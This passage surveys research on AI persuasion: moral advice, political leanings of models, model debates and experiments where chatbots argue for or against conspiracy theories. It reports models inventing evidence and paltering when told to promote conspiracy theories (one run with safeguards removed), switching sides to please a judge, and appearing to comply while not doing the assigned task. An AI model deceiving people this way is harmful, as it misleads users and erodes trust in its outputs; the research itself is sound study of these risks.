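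The size of the effect is also uncertain. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 Americans but, as they had planned, analysed only the 767 who recalled both what the advice was and where it came from. This may exaggerate the effect, because people who went against the advice could be more likely to misremember it as matching their own judgment, and so be excluded.

Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Krügel and colleagues worked out what each participant claimed they would have decided on their own, and those judgments still followed the advice that person had read. Participants thought the advice influenced others slightly more, estimating that 67 per cent of them would have made the same judgment without it.

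It isn't clear whether the arguments themselves persuaded people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, a 2025 follow-up on the bridge dilemma, compared ChatGPT's full answers with versions that gave the recommendation without the reasons. Both versions influenced people's moral judgments. An experimenter could therefore find equal effects in both directions because people defer equally to either recommendation, even if the arguments for one side were stronger. By the time of the follow-up, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley problem and no longer recommended either answer, so the researchers had to reuse its earlier answers.

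*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the Hong Kong experiment described earlier, does report an effect for each direction. Its 53 participants rated minor offences, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The chatbot then spent five minutes encouraging a more lenient view of an offence the participant had rated above 5, or a stricter view of one rated below 5. This is counter-attitudinal assignment, but unusually, the same person could be encouraged to be more lenient about one offence and stricter about another.

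Among the 26 people who did so and returned for the follow-up, the chatbot raised low ratings from 3.2 to 4.4 and lowered high ones from 7.5 to 7.1. Arguing for strictness therefore moved ratings about three times as far as arguing for leniency, while average ratings after the neutral conversations didn't change. People may find it easier to see harm they had overlooked than to excuse harm they have already noticed. But the offences that people rated mildly were different from the ones they rated severely, and the researchers didn't test the difference between the two shifts. With only 26 people, the true difference could easily be much smaller or larger.

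Some of the lasting leniency may not have been caused by the chatbot. People who give a high rating once tend to give a less extreme one next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The researchers found no significant change of this kind straight after the neutral conversations, but two weeks later, high ratings in the neutral condition had fallen too. Participants also barely changed their minds about how much punishment the offenders deserved. Arguing for leniency or for strictness made no significant difference to this straight after the conversation, and only arguing for strictness had a significant effect at the follow-up.

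### Are moral opinions harder to change?

Psychologists call an attitude a moral conviction when a person holds it as a matter of right and wrong, not just preference. Moral convictions might be harder to change by argument than opinions about, say, road tolls. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people often reach moral judgments through feeling and find reasons for them afterwards. If so, attacking the reasons might not change the judgment.

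Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested whether counterarguments from ChatGPT changed the moral judgments of 130 people in Japan, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. Participants judged the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley dilemma on a six-point scale. They then watched a video of ChatGPT producing a counterargument to their answer, read the counterargument aloud and judged again. Tamura and colleagues expected people to be less willing to change their footbridge judgments, because pushing a man to his death provokes a stronger emotional reaction than pulling a switch.

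About 32 per cent of participants reversed their judgment on the switch dilemma and 37 per cent on the bridge dilemma, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures probably overstate how persuasive the arguments were, because there was no control group. The scale also had no midpoint, so a single step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal.

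Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, reached a different conclusion about emotion. In two studies with 1,925 people in total, ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did, but some decisions were hard to sway, particularly those based on negative emotions. The advice also had an asymmetric effect on a non-moral question, with no influence when it recommended taking a small reward immediately.

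Uncertainty may matter more than emotion. In the study by Tamura and colleagues, people were more likely to reverse their judgment on a dilemma if they had found it difficult. On the switch dilemma, people who had felt less confident were also more likely to reverse. Trust in AI made no detectable difference. How easily people change their minds about trolleys may be a poor guide to how they would respond on abortion or eating animals, because many people have spent years defending a position on those issues, while few have thought much about runaway trolleys before an experiment. None of the experiments described here had a model argue both sides of abortion, eating animals or euthanasia.

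The effects on feminism were at least as large as some of those on policies and candidates. Converted to a 0–100 scale, the pro-feminist case moved opinions by about ten points and the opposing case by about four. The average effect was about nine points across the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, and about five in the Canadian and Polish elections. These comparisons are loose because the people, models and instructions all differed, but they don't suggest that moral opinions are immovable.

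If one side holds its view with more conviction than the other, that affects the comparison between directions. Suppose that people who think feminism hasn't gone far enough see it as a matter of basic justice, while many of their opponents are mildly irritated by it. The pro-feminist model would then win more converts even if both arguments were equally good. This could explain why the "too far" model moved its opponents so little, but so could the model's habit of dodging their reasons. Frantzi and colleagues asked people how certain they were only after the conversation, and didn't ask whether they saw the question as a moral one, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

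### Moral premises and factual claims

Most moral arguments include factual claims. Someone who says that eating meat is wrong because farmed animals suffer relies on a factual claim, that the animals suffer, and a moral premise, that their suffering matters enough to make eating them wrong. A model can change a person's conclusion by changing their belief in either one.

The Hong Kong experiment shows how easily a change in moral values can be confused with a change in beliefs about the facts. The researchers instructed the chatbot to emphasise foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences when arguing for strictness, and motives, pressure and missing information when arguing for leniency. Each scenario was one sentence long and left most of these details open. A participant who imagined that the manager in the nepotism scenario was under pressure from his family might judge him less harshly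 without changing their view of nepotism. The researchers concluded that the chatbot had changed core moral values, but people may only have changed their picture of what happened.

On feminism, GPT-4o introduced evidence in the great majority of conversations on both sides. The pro-feminist advantage could have come from better statistics, a more appealing idea of equality, or both. If statistics made the difference, someone could check whether they were accurate and supported the conclusion, but a moral premise can't be checked in the same way. Researchers could have found out which changed by asking participants about their factual beliefs and moral principles separately, before and after the conversation.

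The trolley problem avoids much of this difficulty because the scenario fixes the facts. Everyone knows that either five people will die or one will, so a model can't persuade people by citing a better study. If people change their minds, they have either weighed the moral considerations differently or deferred to the advice. The scenario is very artificial, but its fixed facts make it a good setting for testing whether moral premises alone persuade equally well in both directions.

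Tamura and colleagues have data that could begin to answer this, since some people in each dilemma heard the case for the sacrifice and others heard the case against it. But they report reversals by dilemma and age, not by the direction of the argument. The initial judgments provide a faint hint. About 65 per cent of participants initially approved of diverting the trolley, so most people in that dilemma heard the case against sacrificing one person. Only 27 per cent initially approved of pushing the man, so most people in the bridge dilemma heard the case in favour. The two dilemmas produced similar numbers of reversals, as one would expect if both cases were about equally persuasive, but a difference between the dilemmas could be hiding a real difference between the directions.

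## Does the model argue one side better than the other?

Frantzi and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o's own leaning helped the pro-feminist case. A model could favour one side in several ways. It could refuse to argue for the other side, or agree to and then not really do it. It could comply fully with both requests but argue one side less skilfully. Or it could argue both with equal skill but have better material for one, because its training text contains stronger evidence or more practised arguments for that side. Better material might reflect the actual merits of the case, whereas a refusal reflects only the developer's rules.

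### Refusals and half-hearted answers

Refusals are the easiest imbalance to detect because researchers can count them. Suppose a model moves people eight points towards whichever side it argues, but declines a quarter of requests to argue against a policy. If the refusals move nobody, the case against has an average effect of six points, two fewer than the case for, even though the arguments are equally persuasive. Leaving out the refused conversations doesn't fully fix this, because refusals, like dropout, can unbalance the groups. Claude refused only once in Chen and colleagues' second study, so refusals can't explain the gap in that study.

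Cases where a model appears to comply but doesn't do what the user asked are harder to count. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tests for them with pairs of prompts that request the same task from opposite political sides. In an example from eWeek's article *Anthropic*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks for an argument that it weakens healthcare. A language model then grades the two replies by comparing them. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would count as uneven. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the test also covers how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses.

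Fortune (2025) reported the even-handedness scores that Anthropic published in November 2025:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own replies as well as those of competing models. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader treats such replies.

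OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month earlier, tests the company's own models for specific faults in their replies. MediaPost reports that the three most common were presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side where several views deserve space, and using emotional language that amplifies the user's slant. Refusals on political grounds were rare. According to a summary in the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, the models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. OpenAI reported 30 per cent less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors.

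Both tests measure text, and equally well-argued essays won't necessarily be equally persuasive. A grader can confirm that two essays are equally long, detailed and committed, but readers may still find the key statistic in one decisive and be unmoved by the one in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each scored at least 94 per cent, yet they were among the four models in the study where Chen and colleagues found larger effects in favour of two policies than against them. That gap may have come from the audience, which comparing texts can't detect.

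An even-handedness score also doesn't show which side a model favors. If a model treats the two sides unevenly in a tenth of pairs, it might favor each side equally often or the same side every time, and only the second pattern would produce an overall gap in persuasion. A model can also score high by arguing both sides equally weakly. Fortune reports that Anthropic's standing instructions tell Claude to avoid persuasive rhetoric and unsolicited political opinions, and a model that followed them closely could score well without persuading anyone. In a passage Axios quotes, Anthropic conceded that people haven't settled what counts as political bias or how a test should measure it.

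These tests are most useful for ruling out explanations for a gap in persuasion. If a model scores badly, the gap may simply be due to the model arguing one side less thoroughly.

### Which way do the models lean?

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured the leanings of 43 models. They told each model to pretend to be a US voter and give one-word answers to 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. The questions covered topics such as abortion, gun control and healthcare. They placed the models on the same left–right scale as 60,000 human respondents, using principal component analysis, which finds the single score that best captures how people's answers vary together. This score captures 32 per cent of the variation, so two voters with the same score can still disagree on many questions.

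Every model on the scale fell on the Democratic side. The average strong Republican scored about 4.2 and the average strong Democrat about −3. GPT-4o was among the most liberal models, well to the left of the average strong Democrat. Even the most conservative models, which included Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

A model pretending to be a voter may not reveal its own leaning. When Aldahoul and colleagues instead asked models directly whether they supported or opposed each policy, most gave similar answers, but some stopped answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro took a side on about 87 per cent of questions when playing a voter and about 2 per cent when asked directly. For a model like that, the survey may measure the kind of voter it imagines rather than the side it would take in an ordinary conversation.

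Aldahoul and colleagues therefore also took political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT and gave them to five newer models. Three other models classified each reply as liberal, conservative or neutral. Between 64 and 80 per cent of each newer model's replies were neutral. Among the rest, liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones for every model, by 23.5 percentage points for Mistral Large 3 but only 7.1 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok expressed a good deal of opinion in both directions, but its conservative lean on war and surveillance partly offset its liberal lean on criminal justice. The judges often disagreed with one another, and if they lean left, they may have labelled some liberal replies neutral.

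The overall lean also hides large differences between issues. Aldahoul and colleagues rescaled each issue so that 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican. These are some of their figures for 2022:

| | Healthcare | Gun control | Abortion | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.34 | −0.52 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | −0.21 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
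| Grok 4 | −0.21 | 1.05 | −0.34 | −0.18 |
| Mistral Large | −0.21 | 0.06 | −0.34 | 0.84 |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4 answered the gun control questions like strong Republicans and the healthcare questions like very strong Democrats. Across all models and issues, about half the models' positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3 per cent were to the right of the average strong Republican.

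Each score is based on few questions, six on gun control and eight on policing, so changing one answer can shift a model's score a lot. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models listed have the same score, presumably because they gave the same answers. Still, a model's scores vary enough between issues that its average politics is a poor explanation for a gap on any one of them. An experimenter needs to know how the model leans on that particular issue.

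Part of the leaning comes from a late stage of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions, using example answers and people's ratings of its replies. Aldahoul and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of three models, and all three moved left after tuning. On the 2022 questions, Qwen 2.5 7B moved 3.4 points, Falcon 3 moved 2.9 and Llama 3.1 70B moved 1.0. On the 2024 questions, they moved 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points respectively. The tuned versions all ended up close to the average strong Democrat.

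Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces the leaning or greatly amplifies it. Llama is a partial exception, because its base version was already between the average weak and strong Democrat in 2022. The base models' position near the centre is weak evidence that they were balanced. Qwen gave the conservative answer to 46 per cent of the questions before tuning and 20 per cent after. The first figure could mean that the base version had learned both sides' views equally well, or that it was responding to superficial features of the wording and had no consistent political leaning.

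In a persuasion experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, models that discussed an issue naturally had no detectable effect on people's views, so a leaning did little by itself. It could still matter if it changes how well a model argues an assigned side.

### Do models argue better for a position they already favour?

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this by having models debate questions with no agreed answer. They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas and some matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

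To find each model's prior belief, Carro and colleagues asked it every question five times, required a clear stance, and took the most common answer. They then reworded the questions and kept only the 145 for which none of the four models changed its answer. A "belief" in their study is therefore a stable answer, and they describe the method as relatively weak.

The researchers then told a model that it would have to persuade a judge whose description conflicted with the model's prior belief, and let it choose which side to defend. In one case, the model put professional duty above retribution, and the researchers described the judge as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would like. They switched much less when given no description of the judge (p < 0.0001), both in debates and in consultancy, where a single model answers the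 judge's questions without an opponent. Claude and Gemini switched more in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more in debate.

The debates ran for three rounds, with about 200 words per turn, in two formats. In a simultaneous debate, each model wrote without access to the other's argument for that round. In a sequential debate, the second model had access to the argument the first had just written and took the final turn.

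Speaking second seemed to help a great deal. In every pairing except o3 against Gemini, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, so if order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 and rarely more than 162.

But speaking order may not fully explain the second speaker's wins. The first speaker chose its side, and the second had to argue the other. Suppose both models believe that a teacher should report a student for cheating, but the description of the judge suggests someone who would let it go. The first speaker chooses leniency to please that judge, and the second has to defend reporting. The actual judge wasn't asked to play the person described and was told to be objective. If it also favoured reporting, the second speaker would win both before and after the models swapped roles, even if speaking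 last had no effect.

To compare persuasiveness, Carro and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

In simultaneous debates, o3 scored 110.7, Claude 12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini −88.3. Given the 199-point gap between o3 and Gemini, o3 would be expected to win 76 per cent of their debates, and it won 80 per cent.

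Carro and colleagues then gave each model two ratings, one for debates in which it defended its prior belief and one for debates in which it argued against that belief. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their prior beliefs. The same was true in consultancy, whether the model chose its side or the researchers assigned one.

The final test gave the opposite result. Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare single arguments that the same debater had written for each side of a question. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the debater's prior belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). The models therefore seemed to write better arguments for the side on which they lost more often.

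Carro and colleagues suggest that this may resemble human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, already favoured one side. When different models debated the same question, it chose the same side about 85 per cent of the time, whichever model defended it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that its prior beliefs played a substantial role.

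Suppose the judge and all four debaters favour the same side of a question, and the judge picks that side 85 per cent of the time whatever the debaters write. Models defending their prior belief would then win 85 per cent of debates and models arguing against it would win 15 per cent, a gap of about 300 Elo points even if the arguments were equally good. The arguments for the unpopular side could easily be better and still lose, because GPT-5-chat graded clarity and evidence while Claude 3.5 Haiku decided who was right.

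The questions make it quite likely that one side was easier to defend than the other. Those that survived the consistency check include whether to exaggerate your qualifications to a client and whether to make fun of someone struggling to reach a supermarket shelf. A model that argues against mocking the shopper has the easier side, whatever it believes. Carro and colleagues had each model argue both sides partly because some positions are easier to defend. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't separate the effect of believing a position from the effect of having the easier side.

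A better test would use only questions on which the models disagree. Two equally skilled models, one that favours a position and one that opposes it, would each defend that position against the same opponent. If the model that favours it does better, its prior belief is probably helping. Without that comparison, the finding gives only weak support to Carro and colleagues' conclusion that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

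A model judge's verdict gives even less indication of how people would respond. Language models trained on similar text and tuned in similar ways may share many opinions, so a model judge is likely to agree with a model debater more often than a human audience would. Among people who hold the opposite view to the debater's, the advantage it has when arguing for its own view could disappear or reverse.

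The rules of the debate also matter. Carro and colleagues forbade the debaters to concede, and their models wrote clear, well-evidenced arguments for positions they had rejected. Frantzi and colleagues allowed GPT-4o to concede, and it was hedging and evasive when arguing that feminism had gone too far. The two studies differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but they fit the idea that a model's leaning affects its willingness to argue a side more than its ability to do so.

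### What a leaning can explain

If a model persuades better on the side it leans towards, the leaning may be giving that side an advantage that the evidence doesn't justify. For example, the people who rated answers during tuning may have preferred one party's positions, and the model may have learned to argue for those positions more forcefully. But if the training text contains better evidence for one side, that could lead the model both to favour that side and to argue it more persuasively. We can't tell which explanation is right just from finding that a model is more persuasive on the side it favours.

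The variation between models offers a way to begin separating them. On gun control, GPT-4o answers like a strong Democrat and Claude 4.6 Sonnet like a strong Republican, so an experimenter could have both models argue both sides to people assigned at random. Suppose the effects, in points, were as follows:

| | Argues for stricter gun laws | Argues against |
|---|---|---|
| Model that favours stricter laws | 8 | 5 |
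| Model that opposes them | 6 | 7 |

The case for stricter laws averages seven points across the two models and the case against averages six. The models lean in opposite directions, so this one-point gap would have to come from the issue, the audience or something both models share. Models average 7.5 points when arguing their own side and 5.5 when arguing the other, and this two-point gap is associated with their leanings.

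This comparison would not work for healthcare, where hardly any model leans right. Researchers could instead give the model the strongest evidence and arguments that committed advocates on each side can assemble. If the gap closed, the model had probably lacked good material for one side. If it remained, the model might be using the material badly, or the audience might be more receptive to one side. Closing the gap would not show that the two sides are equally well supported, though. The training text may have contained fewer good arguments for one side because fewer people wrote them down, or because fewer exist. To find out which, someone would have to check the evidence by a standard other than how well it persuades.

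The most direct test would be to change the model's leaning by tuning two copies of one base model on the same tasks, one with ratings from liberals and the other with ratings from conservatives. Both copies would have learned from the same original text, so if each persuaded better for its own raters' side, the difference would have to come from the tuning. If both still persuaded better for the same side, the raters' politics could not be the reason.

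## On questions of fact, does the true side persuade more?

On many questions of fact, we can check which side is better supported without relying on which side people find persuasive. For example, historians can establish that astronauts landed on the Moon. Experimenters can therefore test directly whether the better-supported side persuades more.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports early experiments in which GPT-4 Turbo discussed conspiracy theories with 2,190 people who believed them, using evidence tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still present two months later. The effect doesn't seem to depend on years of published rebuttals. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes later experiments with 1,514 Americans, in which a chatbot also countered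 theories about two very recent events, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025. But the model argued only against the theories in all these experiments, so they don't show whether it would have been just as good at arguing for them.

### Both sides of a conspiracy theory

In 2026, researchers tested persuasion in both directions in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed it and partly doubted it. They then rated a one-sentence version of the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only people who rated it between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. After a conversation of up to ten messages, participants rated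 the theory again.

This experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. Every participant's opinion could move at least 25 points in either direction, and starting opinions didn't determine which side participants heard. The same model argued both sides under matching instructions, and dropout didn't differ between the two groups. Participants chose their own theories, but random assignment spread the theories across both sides.

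The first three experiments used GPT-4o. Study 1 used a variant with its safeguards removed, and Study 2 used the standard model. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for either side. Study 3 used the standard model with instructions to make only accurate claims.

| Study | People | Model argues for the theory | Model argues against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.7 points | 12.1 points |
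| 2. Standard model | 814 | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| 3. Accurate claims only | 818 | 4.6 points | 11.2 points |

In the first two studies, the model persuaded about equally well in both directions. Neither gap was statistically significant. That doesn't establish equality, but these studies were larger than most, so a large advantage for the truth would probably have shown up. If ratings varied about as much as in Study 3, the data are compatible with an advantage for the case against of at most about one point in Study 1 and four points in Study 2.

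The main weakness is that there was no control group, so a general drift towards belief could have hidden an advantage for the case against the theories. That case also may not always have been the true one. Participants' theories ranged from a faked Moon landing to a laboratory origin for COVID-19, which is still in dispute. Including theories that have some support would make any advantage for the truth look smaller.

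Although the average shifts were similar, about 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more in the model's direction, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The case against must therefore also have left more people nearly unmoved, or moved them the wrong way. Perhaps a good rebuttal settles the matter for some people, while a good case for a conspiracy theory mostly makes it seem more plausible. The true side did better if we count large shifts, but about the same if we compare averages.

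### Newer models

Study 4 repeated the test with 1,272 people and four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. Three of the four persuaded people in both directions:

| Model | Argues for the theory | Argues against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 89% |
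| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82% |

Claude was more persuasive when promoting conspiracy theories than when rebutting them, while Gemini was more persuasive when rebutting them. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that both gaps are larger than chance would easily produce. So whether the true side had an advantage depended on the model. A higher share of false claims didn't bring an advantage, since Claude had the lowest share of the three models and was at least as persuasive as the others when arguing for a theory.

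GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued for a conspiracy theory in only 21 per cent of the conversations in which it was told to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and in some it refused. People assigned to hear GPT-5.2 argue for their theory ended up believing it 14 points less. This is a large advantage for the true side, but it is weak evidence about whether true arguments are more persuasive, because most people in that group never heard the false argument.

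In Study 4, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. The case for the theory had much less effect. Even with Claude and Grok, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by only about nine points, and neither increase was quite statistically significant.

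People may be more cautious about what they post than about what they privately believe, since spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. This caution would favour the truth on questions like these, where sharing the conspiracy theory is more embarrassing. On a political or moral question, it would favour whichever opinion a person's friends consider more respectable.

### What the accuracy instruction did

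In Study 3, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory from 11.9 points to 4.6 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.5 to 6.6). The effect of arguing against one barely changed.

Part of the fall came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model was supposed to support the theory but made no real attempt to do so. Often it began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which lowered the average for the whole group.

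The published figures imply that the conversations in which the model did argue for the theory raised belief by about 7.8 points, since the overall effect was 4.6. If the model had always kept to its side, the effect would have fallen from 11.9 points to about 7.8. Weaker persuasion therefore accounts for roughly four points of the drop, and the model abandoning its side accounts for roughly three.

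But the model probably abandoned the theories with the least evidence, leaving it to argue for the more defensible ones. To adjust for this, the researchers estimated which people who heard the case against had theories the model would have been willing to support. Among comparable conversations, the case against was still more persuasive by 3.1 points (interval 0.1 to 6.1), about half of the full 6.6-point gap in Study 3. This is the best evidence in the series that a true case persuades better than a false one when both sides have to stick to accurate claims, but the interval almost includes zero.

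The comparison between Studies 2 and 3 also has a weakness, because participants were not randomly assigned to one study or the other. Those in Study 3 were about 11 years younger on average. The case against had a similar effect in both studies, which is reassuring because an audience that was harder to persuade in general would have resisted that case too.

### Misleading people with true statements

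The accuracy instruction weakened the case for conspiracy theories but didn't eliminate its effect, because a speaker can create a false impression using only true statements, which psychologists call paltering. For example, a speaker could say that NASA no longer has the original recordings of the first Moon walk, and that the American flag seems to wave in some of the footage even though there is no wind on the Moon. Both statements are true, but they mislead if the speaker leaves out that copies of the broadcast survive and that a rod held up the flag, which swung when the astronauts moved the pole.

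*JANUS* (2026), which examines how language models distort factual information, draws on older research into how communicators emphasise some facts over others, describe the same fact differently, change the order of arguments, or give numbers with more or less precision. None of these techniques requires a false statement, so a fact-checker who looks at one claim at a time could approve every sentence of a misleading argument.

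The conspiracy experiments suggest that much of the persuasion came from paltering (misleading people with true statements), even when the model was free to lie. In all three GPT-4o studies, an AI fact-checker rated most of the claims supporting the theories as accurate. In the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2, nearly as much as in the average conversation.

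Accurate claims could raise belief by 11 points in Study 2, which makes it harder to explain why the most accurate conversations in Study 3 raised it by only about five. The instruction to be accurate and truthful may have changed more than the truth of individual claims. A model given that instruction may also add context, admit that the evidence is weak or mention what the other side would say, all of which make it harder to mislead people with true statements. If so, part of the instruction's effect came from making the model argue more honestly, beyond stopping it from inventing things. The experiment didn't test an instruction that banned false claims but encouraged one-sided argument.

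### What happened after a correction

The researchers couldn't ethically leave people believing a conspiracy theory that a chatbot had promoted. Everyone who had heard the case for their theory therefore read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood it. They then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o that had the transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim. Finally, they rated the theory a third time.

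After the correction in Study 1, average belief was 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction lowered belief by nearly 20 points, more than undoing the effect of the first conversation. But belief fell further below its starting level, by 12.1 points, among people who had heard only the case against their theory. The earlier persuasion may not account for all of this difference, because the conversations arguing against the theory weren't identical in the two groups.

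These results don't establish that the truth wins whenever people hear both cases. The correction always came last, which may have given it an advantage because it was freshest in people's minds. It also came with a warning that the first chatbot might have misled them, which could have lowered belief even if the rebuttals had been poor. A fair test would sometimes put the false case second and attach the same warning to the true one. In Study 4, people who had heard the case against their theory also went through the correction procedure, and their belief stayed low. But that second conversation was meant to correct false claims, not to make the best case for the theory.

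The third rating also came straight after the correction. Costello and colleagues showed in 2024 that the effect of arguing against a theory can last for two months. The later experiments didn't follow people up, so it isn't known whether the effect of arguing for a theory would last as long, or whether the correction would hold.

### Can people tell which side is true?

Quiz questions have clearer answers than conspiracy theories. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct answers to two-option questions while a chatbot tried to persuade them to choose one of the options. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for the right or the wrong answer. A control group took the quiz alone.

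People ended up choosing the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 89 per cent of the time when it was right and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. This looks like an enormous advantage for the truth, but people who took the quiz alone already got 70 per cent of the questions right. Comparing accuracy with the control group gives a different picture:

| | Correct answers without a chatbot | Chatbot argues for the right answer | Chatbot argues for the wrong answer |
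|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | +12.2 points | −15.1 points |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | +8.3 points | −17.5 points |

These results don't show a consistent advantage for either side, because which side appears more persuasive depends on the scale. In percentage points, the false side appears more persuasive, though with Claude the gap is small enough to be chance. Accuracy in the Claude study had only about 30 points of room to rise and 70 to fall, and as a share of the available room, the true side did better with both models. In odds, Claude's two effects are almost identical in size, since arguing for the right answer doubled the odds of a correct answer and arguing for the wrong one roughly halved them. DeepSeek's effect in odds was still larger on the false side.

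Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, chose reasoning questions hard enough that people got about half of them right. In their first experiment, 123 students each had five conversations with GPT-4.5. In the last, the model always argued against the student's answer to a question they felt unsure about. It persuaded 76 per cent of students when it was right and 82 per cent when it was wrong. The difference wasn't significant, but a sample this small could have missed a moderate advantage for either side.

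In their first conversation, the students discussed a question they had answered very confidently, and they knew nothing yet about the model's record. The model persuaded 81 per cent of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong (p = 0.08). Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the model was more persuasive when it was right only among people who were already very confident.

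A likely explanation is that people who are confident and right often know why they are right, which helps them spot a bad argument more easily than people who are unsure. If so, the conspiracy experiments may have missed some of the truth's advantage by recruiting only unsure people, those with ratings between 25 and 75. This restriction gave both sides equal room to shift ratings, but it also excluded the people best equipped to reject a false case.

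People can also learn from experience which advisers to trust, but they seem to need feedback. When Jones and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each conversation, models that had always been right went on to persuade them 67 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for models that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the wrong models did no worse than the right ones, persuading people 48 per cent of the time against 38 per cent. In the quizzes that Liu and colleagues ran, people grew slightly more resistant to wrong answers from one question to the next, without becoming less receptive to right ones. Those quiz takers often knew the answer already, which may have let them notice the chatbot's errors by themselves.

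### What carries over to value questions

The true side's advantage on the conspiracy theories was clearest when the model had to be accurate. An accuracy rule helps only to the extent that a disagreement is about facts. It could stop a model arguing for a higher minimum wage from inventing a study showing that no jobs would be lost, but it couldn't determine how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for better pay. The rule should weaken one side of a value question if that side depends more on false claims, but there is no reason to expect it to favour either side if both can make their case with true ones.

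The results from the elections in Canada and Poland fit this expectation. Lin and colleagues told models to stick to facts, and those models persuaded about equally well for both candidates, despite a small gap in accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more persuasive methods tend to produce less accurate models. This suggests that requiring accuracy might weaken persuasion on political issues, but not that it would weaken one side more than the other.

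Applying an accuracy rule to a value question could also give one side an advantage that has nothing to do with the truth. GPT-4o sometimes abandoned a conspiracy theory because the facts contradicted it, and a fact-checker could confirm that it was right to do so. A model might likewise abandon a moral position because its training had made that position seem mistaken, as may have happened when GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far. People would then hear a weaker case for one side, and fact-checking could not establish whether that was justified.

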